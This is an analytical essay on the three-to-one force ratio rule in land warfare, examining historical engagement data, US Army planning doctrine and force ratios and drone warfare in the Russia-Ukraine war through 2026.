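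Dupuy's followers were unimpressed for a different reason. Biddle had sorted existing theories into those based on numbers, on technology and on force employment. In The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Woodford questioned whether those were the only possibilities. Dupuy's model is a counterexample because it combined all three, and Dupuy had concluded long before Biddle that armies adapt to deadlier weapons.

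This is a fair claim to priority, but the two theories differ. Dupuy's quality factor rated an army as a whole, while Biddle named the practices that should make the difference and explained how each one reduces losses. Analysts can therefore use his theory to make predictions about an army that has never fought, if someone has watched it train. Woodford also pointed out that, by Biddle's own account, forecasts based on force employment had a poor record. Before *Military Power*, these forecasts were mostly the informal judgements of officers and historians, and Biddle did not show in the book that his own approach could predict a future war any better.

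### What follows for the three-to-one rule

If Biddle is broadly right, the defender's advantage has no fixed size, because the force ratio an attacker needs depends on what both armies do and can change during a war as they learn. The three-to-one rule would then fit best when both sides use the modern system and the defender has had time to prepare a deep position. According to Davis, Mearsheimer had attached similar conditions to the rule. Under other conditions, the ratio could be far too high or far too low. The American troop at 73 Easting was locally outnumbered and won easily, while the British at Goodwood had about three tanks for each German tank, or somewhat fewer, and failed.

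Raising the force ratio may also be the wrong remedy when an attack fails. A commander whose troops advance in the open could double their number and gain little while suffering more casualties. In the example of the ten positions, exposed attackers would need 21 times as many men as attackers who used cover, and no army can find that many. Training them to use cover and suppression would reduce the number needed, but it takes months or years, which a commander in the middle of an offensive rarely has.

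An attacker who does not outnumber the defender can hope to win only if the defender is careless. The attacker cannot make the defender careless, and may not find out whether he is until the battle starts. Surprise can help, because troops who have not yet dug in or moved their reserves are exposed whatever their training. But a defender who has depth still has his reserves intact after the forward positions fall, which gives him a second chance.

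Biddle acknowledged that a weapon able to reliably find and destroy any target, regardless of terrain or concealment, would undermine his theory. Cover and dispersion would no longer protect anyone, and numbers and technology might then decide battles on their own. In 2004 he saw no such weapon coming, and he later reexamined the question for the war in Ukraine.

Forecasts of American losses in the Gulf War show how wrong analysts can be when they leave out force employment. In *Military Power*, Biddle compared the forecasts published before the war with the actual number. The closest was too high by a factor of more than two, and the next closest by a factor of six. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were over 200 times too high. The forecasters had good information about how many tanks and men Iraq had but knew much less about how the Iraqis would use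 them.

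## The US Army's version of the rule and the test against 672 engagements, 1991 to 2019

If Biddle is right, no fixed force ratio can predict whether an attack will succeed. The US Army has nevertheless given its planners force ratios since at least 1991, and in 2014 one of its main manuals presented the three-to-one rule as historical fact. Christopher Lawrence checked that claim against several hundred recorded engagements.

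### From a planning aid to a claim about history

The earliest printed version Lawrence knows of is in *Student Text 100-9*, which the Army's Command and General Staff College issued in July 1991 to teach officers how to plan. According to the passage, which the Dupuy Institute reprints, a defender has historically had "approximately a 50-50 probability" of defeating an attacker with about three times his "equivalent strength".

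The college used this to instruct planners to begin by placing, on each route into their sector, a unit one size smaller than the enemy unit they expect there. For example, a US battalion would face a regiment, which has about three battalions. Lawrence considers this reasonable as a first step, because the commander can later reinforce the battalion, give it artillery and aircraft, or pull it back to better ground.

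The ratio was taught before the text appeared. The former tank company commander whose rough calculation appeared in the first section recalls a 1983 course that mentioned 3:1 and used a planning sheet with ratios of 1:6 for the covering force in front, 1:3 for the main battle area and 1:6 for the reserve area. He also shows that the same pairing of units can produce different ratios. A Soviet regiment had up to 14 companies, and an American battalion had three, four or five, depending on its type and the year, so the ratio of a regiment to a battalion could be 4.7, 3.5 or 2.8 to 1.

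By July 2019 the Army had a full table of "historical minimum planning ratios" in a draft planning guide:

| Mission of the planner's own side | Own strength to enemy strength | Force ratio (attacker ÷ defender) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1:6 | 6 |
| Deliberate defence | 1:3 | 3 |
| Hasty defence | 1:2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hasty attack | 2.5:1 | 2.5 |
| Deliberate attack | 3:1 | 3 |
| Counterattack | 1:1 | 1 |
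| Penetration (leading unit) | 18:1 | 18 |

In the attack and defence rows, 3:1 gives the attacker just enough men for a deliberate attack and the defender just enough for a deliberate defence, which makes sense if both have about an even chance. The step from a hasty to a deliberate defence, from 2.5 to 3, is proportionally close to the step in Dupuy's factors, from 1.3 to 1.5. The Army's figures are higher, however, since on rolling ground Dupuy's factors put the two sides level at about 1.7 for a hasty defence and 2.0 for a prepared one.

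The 18:1 ratio for a penetration applies only to the unit leading the breakthrough, on a very narrow front. Lawrence (2018), in *U.S. Army Force Ratios*, criticised an earlier figure of 9:1, which came with an unreferenced mention of Operation Cobra, the American breakout from Normandy in July 1944. He did not doubt that the Americans had 9:1 somewhere during Cobra, but succeeding at that ratio does not show that attackers need it. For the operation as a whole, the CDB90 database gives 126,000 attackers and 30,700 defenders, or 4.1:1.

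In May 2014 the US Army published *Field Manual 6-0*, its guide to how commanders and staffs work. Lawrence objected to its statement, quoted by the Dupuy Institute, that "historically, defenders have over a 50 percent probability" of defeating an attacker about three times as strong. The 1991 wording had given the defender about even odds. The new statement was also hard to reconcile with the planning table, because a commander who attacked at the minimum ratio of 3:1 would, according to the manual, probably lose.

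According to the Dupuy Institute's *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, the manual warned that the comparison of combat power was "largely subjective" and told planners not to recommend a plan solely on the arithmetic of force ratios. The manual then referred them to the table of minimum ratios without explaining whether to count troops or weapons.

The Army's planning process is now in another manual, *Field Manual 5-0*. Its 2024 edition prints the same ratios as the 2019 draft, according to *Mastering the Correlation of Forces*, an article by Pires, Lusiani and Shawlinski, three instructors at the Army's Sergeants Major Academy. The 2024 table gives 3:1 for attacking a defender in a prepared or fortified position. The instructors treat 3:1 as a useful baseline that can mislead. In their example, three light infantry battalions attack one armoured battalion, which satisfies the rule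 by headcount. But if the armoured battalion is worth four of the infantry ones (a value they invented), the real ratio is 0.75:1. They add that the Army prescribes no formula for such values, so each planner has to supply his own.

### How often attackers won

Lawrence used the Dupuy Institute's database of division-level engagements, which had grown to 752 cases by the time of his test. He had both a force ratio, based on headcounts, and an outcome for 672 of them, 576 of which come from the Second World War. He then removed 102 Second World War cases in which the attacker had made only a limited effort, such as a battalion probing the enemy line while the rest of its division waited. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios* gives both versions:

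| Force ratio | All 672: engagements | All 672: attacker won | Trimmed 570: engagements | Trimmed 570: attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| 0.25–0.49 | 9 | 22% | 8 | 25% |
| 0.50–0.99 | 77 | 42% | 62 | 52% |
| 1.00–1.49 | 150 | 55% | 133 | 62% |
| 1.50–1.99 | 123 | 59% | 108 | 66% |
| 2.00–2.49 | 56 | 71% | 49 | 80% |
| 2.50–2.99 | 53 | 83% | 48 | 83% |
| 3.00–3.49 | 48 | 69% | 40 | 70% |
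| 3.50–3.98 | 30 | 77% | 29 | 76% |
| 4.06–5.87 | 66 | 65% | 55 | 73% |
| 6.06–7.90 | 17 | 88% | 17 | 88% |
| 8.20–17.87 | 22 | 100% | 17 | 100% |
| 56 and above | not listed | not listed | 2 | 100% |

The rows for the full set add up to only 653 of the 672 engagements. The missing 19 are almost certainly attacks at more than 18:1. The trimmed set includes two of these, and the other rows account for only 85 of the 102 engagements removed, which leaves 17 more.

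The even-odds claim clearly fails. At force ratios between 3.00 and 3.98, attackers won 56 of 78 engagements. With an even chance of winning, they would have done that well less than one time in a thousand. Attackers already won half their engagements at about 1:1.

The success rate also falls from 83% just below 3:1 to 69% just above it, which is surprising if greater numbers help the attacker. Trimming the data barely changes this, so small probes do not explain it. Most of the drop comes from combining different wars. Among the trimmed Second World War cases, attackers won 82% at 2.52–2.99 and 79% at 3.00–3.49, and the rate stayed near 80% from 2:1 to 6:1. In the other wars, attackers won only five of the 14 engagements at 3.00–3.49 and 4.06–5.87. Several of the other nine were failed Syrian attacks on Israeli positions on the Golan Heights in 1973.

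Lawrence's smaller collections differ much more from one another. He grouped the ratios differently in each, so the column headings here are approximate:

| Collection | Up to 1:1 | 1:1 to 2:1 | 2:1 to 3:1 | 3:1 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 672 engagements, 1904–1991 | 39% of 88 | 57% of 273 | 77% of 109 | 74% of 183 |
| Western Allies and Germans, 1944 | 0% of 5 | 79% of 48 | 90% of 21 | 100% of 42 |
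| Germans attacking Soviets, 1943 | 80% of 5 | 94% of 17 | 100% of 21 (no upper limit) | – |
| Soviets attacking Germans, 1943 | 30% of 10 | 50% of 11 | 56% of 9 | none |
| Battles of 1600–1900 | 54% of 94 | 59% of 109 | 52% of 23 | 71% of 17 |
| American Civil War | 14% of 14 | 31% of 26 | 50% of 6 | 100% of 3 |

For 1944, Lawrence counted every advance as a win, which partly explains the perfect record at high ratios. Attackers seem to have had a much harder time in Italy, where American attacks on the Germans at ratios of 1.22–1.49 succeeded in only 42% of 26 cases, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Lessons of History*. The mountains probably contributed, and a stricter definition of winning may have too.

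The 1943 figures cover the fighting around Kharkov and Kursk, where the German and Soviet armies both attacked. At roughly equal numbers, the Germans won four in five of their attacks and the Soviets won three in ten. That gap in success rates is larger than the one between attacks at 1:1 and 3:1 in the full set. Lawrence concludes that, unit for unit, the Germans were two or three times better than their opponents. A reader on the Dupuy Institute's site objects that much of the difference was due to equipment, and claims without a source that Germany spent about three times as much per soldier as the Soviet Union in 1943. If so, some of the advantage Lawrence attributes to skill came from firepower, which troop counts leave out.

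In the battles of 1600–1900, the force ratio made almost no difference below 3:1. Of the 12 battles between 2.5:1 and 3.5:1, attackers won nine. The three exceptions were Buena Vista (1847), Inkerman (1854) and Belfort (1871), and Lawrence thinks the defenders had better troops in each.

The 49 American Civil War battles in that collection show the largest advantage for defenders. Lawrence considers them a particularly good test because both armies had the same weapons and doctrine and officers from the same academy. Attackers won 10 of the 40 battles in which they had less than 2:1, and six of the nine in which they had more. The even-odds ratio was therefore about 2, close to what Dupuy's factors give for rolling ground, though nine battles is a small sample. Lawrence's 30 engagements from the First World War and other wars before 1939 show a similar pattern, with attackers winning three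 of 18 below 2:1 and seven of 12 above it. He considers that set too small to support conclusions, and a larger First World War sample, described below, does not match it.

### The casualty test

Lawrence also tested the RAND version of the rule, under which attacker and defender lose equal fractions of their forces at 3:1. If it were right, a chart of force ratios against exchange ratios would have a cluster of points where both equal 3. Lawrence's article, which the Dupuy Institute reprints, plots the 628 division-level engagements for which he had both figures, and only one falls near that point. Only one of the 243 battles of 1600–1900 does. The two older Army rules for casualties did no better.

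When force ratio is plotted against exchange ratio, most points cluster at low values of both. The few others spread along the two axes, so engagements with a very high value of one ratio had a low value of the other. RAND's version of the rule requires both ratios to be high, and few attacks met that condition.

The test is harsher than necessary, because RAND's rule describes an average for prepared defences in mixed terrain, and Lawrence plotted engagements of every kind. But the database has 48 engagements at force ratios between 3.00 and 3.49 alone. If the rule were correct, more than one point should have fallen near the predicted value, unless hardly any of those defenders had prepared positions.

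Lawrence thinks the force ratio affects losses only indirectly. It is one of several things that help decide who wins, and the outcome then affects how many men each side loses. For example, some of a beaten defender's men are taken prisoner, and prisoners count as losses.

Exchange ratios are less erratic when averaged over many battles. The Dupuy Institute's *Modeling, Simulation & Wargaming* reports figures for a set of engagements that includes the Rapido River crossings in Italy, where in one operation the Americans lost 48 men for each German. When the Americans attacked, they lost 2.41 men for each German without weighting, and 1.06 after Lawrence weighted the figures so that small, lopsided fights counted for less. When the Germans attacked, they lost 0.84 men for each American. Each army appears once as attacker and once as defender, so combining the two figures should roughly cancel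 out a constant difference in quality. The geometric mean of 1.06 and 0.84 is 0.94, so attackers lost slightly fewer men than defenders. They also outnumbered the defenders, by 1.65:1 in the American attacks and 1.27:1 in the German ones, so in both cases they lost about two thirds as large a fraction of their force as the defenders did.

Some training software nevertheless uses the rule. JICM, a RAND theatre model that the Army War College has used, calculates losses from a version of it. Lawrence worries that officers who train on such a model will learn to wait for odds they don't need. He also describes a 2017 report on a training model for the US Joint Staff. The model's developers checked its results against three real operations and against the 3:1 rule itself. A model that matches the rule may only be reproducing the assumption that Lawrence's data contradict.

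### A second database

Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, ran a similar test for a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. He used the Army's CDB90 database and counted attacker victories in 543 battles from 16 campaigns:

| Force ratio | Battles | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 144 | 51% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 104 | 49% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 88 | 61% |
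| 2 to 2.5 | 63 | 62% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 38 | 66% |
| 3 or more | 106 | 68% |

The attacker's success rate rises by about 12 percentage points at 1.5:1 and only slowly after that. Attackers with 3:1 or more won about two-thirds of their battles. Yigit concludes that the force ratio is a valid but uncertain predictor of who wins.

Yigit's collection overlaps with Lawrence's, so it does not independently confirm Lawrence's results. Both have 49 Civil War battles, with 16 wins for the attacker. Yigit's table also contains at least one error. It gives attackers 12 wins in the 13 Thirty Years' War battles they fought with equal or smaller numbers, but his own list of those battles shows only eight wins. Correcting this lowers the top row from 51% to 49%.

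His average for outnumbered attackers combines very different results from different wars. They won five of 16 battles in the Second World War but 11 of 15 in the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. In his 124 battles of the First World War, attackers with odds between 1:1 and 2:1 won 57% of the time, which contradicts Lawrence's smaller sample.

Yigit defends the force ratio by calling the counterexamples exceptions, noting that the Israelis had air superiority in 1973 and that the British at Ulundi in 1879 had far better weapons than the Zulus, who attacked them at 3.8:1. He argues that the concept holds up well once these exceptions are set aside, but removing the cases that don't fit would make almost any rule look valid. Those battles show that the number of men is a poor measure of strength when weapons differ.

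For the Second World War, Yigit fitted a curve to the battles in which the attacker had more men. On this curve, the attacker's chance of winning rises from 62% at 1:1 to 72% at 3:1, a smaller rise than in Lawrence's table. He reports that the relationship just misses statistical significance, but the calculation he prints tests how closely the curve fits the battles, not whether the force ratio has any effect.

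### What a headcount leaves out

The Army's table applies 3:1 to prepared or fortified positions, but Lawrence's tables combine every kind of defence, including hasty ones. The difference matters much more to a commander facing bunkers than it does for the 2014 sentence, which made no such distinction. CDB90 records five failed American attacks on Japanese positions on Okinawa in 1945, at force ratios from 2.9 to 7.1. Helmbold and Khan suspected errors in the records of the 1940s because results like these fitted their curve so badly, but strong positions would produce the same pattern. Commanders may also bring more men when they expect a strong defence. High force ratios would then appear most often in the hardest attacks, making superior numbers look less useful than they are.

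Counting whole divisions causes a different problem when only part of a division attacks. If a battalion of 800 men probes a line held by 5,000 and the rest of its 15,000-man division stays put, the database records an attack at 3:1. Lawrence was right to look for these cases, but the printed percentages imply that attackers had won at most one of the 33 engagements he removed below 1.5:1, compared with 18 of the 30 he removed from the listed rows above 2.5:1. This difference is suspicious because a commander who calls off a failing attack early leaves a record that looks much like a limited attack. Some of the removed cases may therefore have been real defeats, and the 52% success rate for outnumbered attackers in the trimmed set is probably too high.

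The armies' quality distorts the low end of the table as well. The Dupuy Institute's *War by Numbers* reports that outnumbered attackers won 76% of 17 engagements in the Arab–Israeli wars. The Israelis made 16 of those attacks, and the Iraqis made the other and lost. In its data on the Gulf War of 1991, the Iraqi army made all four of the failed attacks. These figures reflect what the Israeli and coalition armies could do against particular enemies, so an ordinary army could not expect the same success at the same force ratio.

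The phrase "equivalent strength" appears in both the 1991 text and the 2014 manual. Lawrence's test is fair if the phrase means numbers of men, but he tested a different claim if it means something like combat power. The western Allies in 1944 usually had more artillery and far more aircraft than the Germans, so an attack at 1.5:1 in men could have been 2:1 or 3:1 in firepower. Scoring the weapons would move many Allied victories to higher ratios in the table and make attacking look harder. The Army never defined the unit, so nobody can work out how far the results would shift.

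### How commanders' choices hide the defender's advantage

The most serious limitation is the one Dupuy noticed, that commanders choose when to fight. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that an attacker's chance of winning depends on the force ratio and on conditions such as surprise, ground and the state of the troops:

| Conditions for the attacker | Chance of winning at 1:1 | At 2:1 | At 3:1 |
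|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Ordinary | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Good | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The defender has a real advantage here, since an ordinary attack needs 2:1 for an even chance. Suppose that each force ratio offers 300 opportunities to attack, with 100 under each set of conditions. If generals took every opportunity, they would win 90 of 300 attacks at 1:1, or 30%. But a sensible general attacks only when he has at least an even chance. At 1:1 he attacks only under good conditions and wins 60 of 100. At 2:1 he also attacks under ordinary conditions and wins 130 of 200, or 65%.

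Defenders choose too. Suppose a defender withdraws without a fight whenever the attacker's chance is 90% or more. At 3:1 this removes the attacks made under good conditions, and only the ordinary ones reach the historical record:

| Force ratio | Success if attackers took every opportunity | Success if attackers choose | Success if both sides choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2:1 | 50% | 65% | 65% |
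| 3:1 | 63% | 80% | 70% |

From the last column alone, a historian would conclude that attackers usually win at any odds and that tripling their numbers raises their chance of winning by ten percentage points. He would not see that the defender's position was worth a two-to-one advantage. The actual data look much like this column. Attackers won 49% of Yigit's battles at odds between 1:1 and 1.5:1 and 68% at 3:1 or more. Yigit notes that a battle usually happens only if each side thinks it has some chance of winning.

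Real commanders misjudge conditions, and many attack because their superiors order them to, so selection in the records is weaker than in the example, though no one has measured by how much. When generals can refuse bad odds, the records make attacking look easier than it is, so the even-odds ratio of about 1:1 in Lawrence's tables is probably too low for an attacker with no special advantage.

The Army's 2014 sentence was a claim about history, and it is wrong, since attackers at around 3:1 won most of the engagements on record. The 1991 text also used 3:1 to decide how thinly a defender could spread his units at the start. Whether the ratio is right for that purpose depends on what would happen if the enemy attacked wherever the defender was weak, including places where a cautious general would have held back. That can't be determined from records of attacks that generals chose to make,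 and the ratio that gives an attacker even odds against a prepared position could be 1.5, 2 or 3.

Lawrence is more concerned about officers who are too cautious. He asks whether the Army is training a new generation of officers like George McClellan, the Union general known for overestimating his enemy and hesitating to attack. In Lawrence's trimmed Second World War data, attacks were most often made at odds between 1:1 and 1.5:1, and 63% of them succeeded. But those attackers had mostly chosen their opportunities, so officers who took the table as permission to attack at such odds would win less often.

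## Force ratios in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

The records that Lawrence and Yigit used end in 1991, before armies had small drones. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022, offers a more recent test. Both armies have made large attacks, some at very high force ratios, and several of those attacks failed. But the troop counts are less reliable than in the older records. Both sides keep their numbers secret, and most published ratios come from officers or officials of one side, who may want to overstate or understate them.

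| Episode | Published force ratio | State of the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian advance on Kyiv, February–March 2022 | 12:1 on the main route | Few troops, not in prepared positions | Failed; Russia withdrew |
| Ukrainian attack in Kharkiv region, September 2022 | 8:1, from one Russian-installed official | Thin line of worn-down units | Rapid breakthrough |
| Ukrainian southern offensive, June–November 2023 | 2:1 in units as planned, perhaps 0.5:1 as fought | Prepared and forewarned | Failed |
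| Ukrainian entry into Kursk region, August 2024 | Uncertain | Lightly held border | Fast gains, mostly lost by spring 2025 |
| Russian offensives in Donetsk region, 2024 to November 2026 | 6:1 near one town | Deep, fortified and watched by drones | Slow gains, no breakthrough |

### Kyiv at twelve to one

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, a 2022 study by Zabrodskyi and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reports that the Russians had a 12:1 advantage on the route to Kyiv from Gomel in Belarus. Ukraine's generals expected the main attack in Donbas, in the east, and kept about half of their manoeuvre forces there. No major formation covered the Gomel route. Ukraine ordered troops north only about seven hours before the invasion, so many were still moving when it began. The Russians had this advantage even though Ukraine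 also sent special forces and formed new battalions from reservists and military cadets.

The figure rests on Ukrainian staff records. RUSI's own summary, *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, tells readers to treat the study as testimony, because much of the material behind it was still secret. The ratio describes only one route in the first days. Across the whole war zone, Russia had about 2,800 tanks and its Donbas proxies another 400, against Ukraine's 900. Russia's advantage in artillery pieces was only a little over 2:1.

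In Lawrence's records, attackers won all 22 engagements at ratios between 8.2 and 17.9. The Russian advance on Kyiv involved more than one engagement, but it failed at 12:1, partly because most Russian units received their orders only a day ahead and did not expect heavy fighting. They drove in road columns, some with unloaded weapons and with maps that predated the towns on their route. Several units took the same roads and blocked the junctions. Men at the back of a column can't shoot, a problem the Israeli tank battalion also had at Ein-A-Tinna. In the forests near Chernihiv, tanks fought at ranges of 100 to 200 metres, and the Russians could not use their full numbers. Two Ukrainian artillery brigades meanwhile shelled the columns, and for about six weeks Ukraine's artillery matched Russia's.

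By 25 March 2022 the Russians were withdrawing from Kyiv, according to Kofman's *The Russia-Ukraine War Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics*. Ukrainian defenders with no prepared positions had beaten a Russian force with an enormous local advantage in numbers, mostly because the Russians exposed their troops and could use few of them at once. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also attributes the defeat to poor planning, logistics and readiness.

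### Kharkiv, the south and Kursk

The best-known ratio for Kharkiv comes from Vitaly Ganchev, whom Russia had installed to run the occupied part of the region. He said on Russian television that the Ukrainians had outnumbered the Russians by eight to one. He was explaining his own side's defeat and had every reason to exaggerate, but *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024) gives grounds for thinking the imbalance was large. Russia had invaded with too few men for such a long front, its units near Kharkiv had suffered heavily in Donbas, and a Ukrainian attack at Kherson, in the south, had drawn its reserves away.

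Ukraine began its attack at Kherson on 29 August 2022, about a week before the one at Kharkiv, after months of publicity about its aims. Russia had sent some of its best troops there and prepared a deep defence of three lines. The Ukrainians made early gains, then slowed as their losses mounted, and the Russians left in October and November only because Ukrainian fire on the river crossings threatened their supplies. With much the same weapons, the Ukrainian army broke through quickly at Kharkiv, where the defence was thin. This contrast is roughly what Biddle's theory predicts, although the force ratios probably differed as well.

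For 2023, Ukraine planned to attack on 30 kilometres of front in the south with 12 armoured and mechanised brigades and to isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days. If it moved fast enough, it would have to beat only six Russian regiments. The ratio would then be 2:1 in units and probably somewhat higher in men, since a brigade is usually larger than a regiment. If all 12 brigades had attacked at once, there would have been one for every 2.5 kilometres of front. Posen had suggested a limit of about one for every four kilometres for armoured forces in Germany, so the brigades would have had to attack in waves.

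The offensive did not follow this plan. Ukraine spread its troops and ammunition over several lines of attack. Newly raised brigades led the assault while experienced ones held the rest of the line. Western equipment arrived late, leaving less time for training. Russia knew exactly where the attack would fall and roughly when. Once the first assaults had failed, it could use all 105,000 troops in the sector. If the 12 brigades had 4,000 men each, the force ratio was then about 0.46:1. This ratio is crude, because Ukraine also used other units and many of the 105,000 were not at the front, but it shows how quickly a planned local superiority can disappear. In Davis's model, too, the benefit of massing lasts only until the defender's reserves arrive.

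Watling and colleagues worked with the Ukrainian General Staff and used its declassified figures, and they state that their analysis is not impartial. They prefer those figures because the staff compiled them the same way throughout, which makes comparisons over time more reliable than any single total.

They also judged, in July 2024, that Ukraine could not mount new offensives in the foreseeable future. On 6 August Ukraine sent troops across the border into Russia's Kursk region, where conscripts and border guards held a thin line. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, put the attackers at up to 1,000, and later estimates reached 10,000 or more. Because these estimates vary so widely and there is no agreed count of the defenders, any force ratio would be a guess. Surprise again gave the attacker a temporary advantage, and Ukraine's commander claimed control of about 1,000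 square kilometres within a week. By November, American officials estimated that Russia had gathered about 50,000 troops for a counterattack, including North Koreans, and by the spring of 2025 Ukraine had lost nearly all the ground.

### Donetsk: six to one and fifty metres a day

Russia has attacked in Donetsk region almost continuously since early 2024. In the autumn of 2026 it concentrated on Dobropillia, a small town that helps protect the fortified cities further north. Kyrylo Dubrovskyi, a lieutenant colonel in the Ukrainian corps defending the area, estimated that Russians outnumbered Ukrainians there by about six to one (*Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles*, Hindustan Times, 2026, reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*). His estimate may compare infantry only or include troops well behind the front.

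A high local force ratio can coexist with a much lower ratio across the theatre. In January 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, put his country's forces at 880,000 against 600,000 Russians, and explained that Ukraine had to guard all its territory while Russia could concentrate its troops. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the Ukrainian figure covers the whole armed forces. But Russia clearly gained its local advantage by weakening other sectors. According to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026), Russian commanders weakened their positions where Donetsk, Dnipropetrovsk and Zaporizhzhia regions meet in order to push at Dobropillia, and by 2 December they had not broken through.

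Seth Jones and Riley McCabe's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (CSIS, 2026) divides the straight-line distance the front moved in each main offensive by the number of days. Its figures appear below with two from earlier CSIS work, reported in Komersant's *15 meters per day*, and two for 1943 from Jones and McCabe's *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine* (2025).

| Offensive | Attacker | Metres per day |
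|---|---|---|
| Opening phases of the war, 2022 | Both sides | about 3,000 to over 7,000 |
| Chasiv Yar, from February 2024 | Russia | 15 |
| Kupiansk (Kharkiv region), from November 2024 | Russia | 23 |
| Avdiivka to Pokrovsk, February 2024 – January 2026 | Russia | 70 |
| Kostiantynivka, August 2025 – June 2026 | Russia | 50 |
| Sloviansk, December 2025 – June 2026 | Russia | 90 |
| Oleksandrivka, January – June 2026 | Ukraine | 90 |
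| Leningrad, 1943 | Soviet Union | 1,000 |
| Kursk–Oboyan, 1943 | Germany | 3,220 |

These averages include weeks without any advance, and they depend on the start and end dates the analysts chose. They also measure speed rather than the break-even force ratio, which expresses the defender's advantage. An army may advance slowly to save men or because it has too few vehicles. Still, Ukraine's attack at Oleksandrivka was only as fast as Russia's fastest recent attack, towards Sloviansk, so slow progress was not limited to the Russian army.

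Russia's slow advance then nearly stopped. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front from published footage, estimates that Russia gained about 4,850 square kilometres in 2025 and only about 120 in the first ten months of 2026. In October, Russia lost more ground than it took for the second month in a row (Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). In November, it made a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres, according to AFP's calculation from ISW data (Arab News, *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*).

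Even these maps are open to dispute. Cole reports that ISW found that Russia lost territory in Donetsk region in October, but *Як змінилася лінія фронту Донеччини і де просунулись росіяни* (2026), a monthly analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Вільне Радіо, counts about 70 square kilometres of Russian gains there that month. Small Russian groups often slip past Ukrainian positions without controlling the ground behind them, so analysts have to decide when an area has changed hands.

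### What the losses imply

CSIS estimates that between February 2022 and June 2026 Russia suffered about 1.4 million casualties (killed, wounded and missing) and Ukraine between 525,000 and 625,000, or 2.2 to 2.7 Russian casualties for each Ukrainian one. Ukraine also attacked during this period, so this is not purely a ratio of attackers' to defenders' losses. CSIS puts the ratio at nearly 8:1 for the first half of 2026 but does not explain how it reached that figure. It attributes much of the change to Ukrainian drones.

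Its other numbers allow a rough check of the 8:1 ratio. Russia was losing 30,000 to 34,000 men a month in 2026, so that ratio would mean Ukraine was losing about 4,000. Ukraine's average over the whole war was 10,000 to 12,000 a month. Ukrainian losses could have fallen by two thirds, since Ukraine rarely sends infantry into the most dangerous ground, but the 8:1 claim needs better support.

The Russian figure in the ratio is better supported than the Ukrainian one. The Russian outlet Important Stories analysed leaked state registry data and found nearly 500,000 military deaths by late September 2026, UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast* reports. CSIS's figure of 400,000 to 450,000 deaths by June is consistent with that. No comparable check on the Ukrainian total appears alongside the registry count, and CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts*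 warns that both sides have political reasons to inflate or shrink the numbers.

With a 6:1 advantage at Dobropillia, the Russian force would shrink less than half as fast, proportionally, as the defending force if it took 2.5 losses for each Ukrainian loss. If it took 8, it would shrink a third faster than the defending force. The national exchange ratio may not hold in that sector, and both armies receive replacements. CSIS estimates that Russia recruits about 27,000 men a month, fewer than it loses.

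Russian troops took or consolidated 196.5 square kilometres in November 2026 but lost other ground, leaving a net gain of 19.9. The Ukrainian General Staff counted 68,104 Russians killed or seriously wounded that month, or about 350 for each square kilometre taken. ISW divided the same count by the net gain and got about 3,424 per square kilometre, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). That widely repeated figure is misleading because losses per square kilometre of net gain can be almost any number when the net gain is close to zero.

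### Why superior numbers are hard to use

In earlier wars an attacker could gather troops out of the defender's sight, or at least beyond the reach of most of his guns. Small drones have made this much harder. A first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into its target using its onboard camera, costs roughly 200 to 1,000 dollars and flies 5 to 15 kilometres, according to a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. Other drones watch the ground continuously, and larger ones strike far behind the front. The Hornet, which uses AI to recognise vehicles and steer itself in the last part of its flight, costs about 6,000 dollars and reaches 150 kilometres. CSIS describes a "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometres deep in which movement is difficult.

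A column that enters this zone comes under attack long before it reaches the defenders, so the Russians often send no more than half a dozen soldiers at a time, on foot, hoping that some get through. As a result, an army that outnumbers its enemy six to one reaches the enemy's trenches with only a few soldiers at a time.

The square law gives a rough idea of how much attackers lose by attacking in small groups. Suppose that 600 attackers face 100 defenders, with equal kill rates. If all 600 attack together, they win with about eight losses. If they attack in 100 successive groups of six, each group reduces the square of the number of defenders by only 36. All 600 attackers are lost, and √(10,000 − 3,600) = 80 defenders remain, an exchange ratio of 30 attackers per defender. A single attack by 60 men would also have killed 20 defenders.

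The example assumes that every defender can fire at every group and that the attackers bring no supporting weapons. Both assumptions favor the defender, which is one reason even the highest estimates for the real war are far below 30. The example still shows how a defender can cancel a sixfold advantage by making the enemy attack one group at a time, even if each defending soldier kills no faster than each attacker.

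Drones also kill many attackers before they reach the defenders. Ukrainian drone operators claim that Russian units infiltrating on foot lose 14 of every 15 soldiers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. At that rate, a 6:1 advantage at the start of the approach would fall to 0.4:1 by the end. But drone operators are poor judges of how many men they missed, and if half the attackers arrived, the ratio would still be 3:1.

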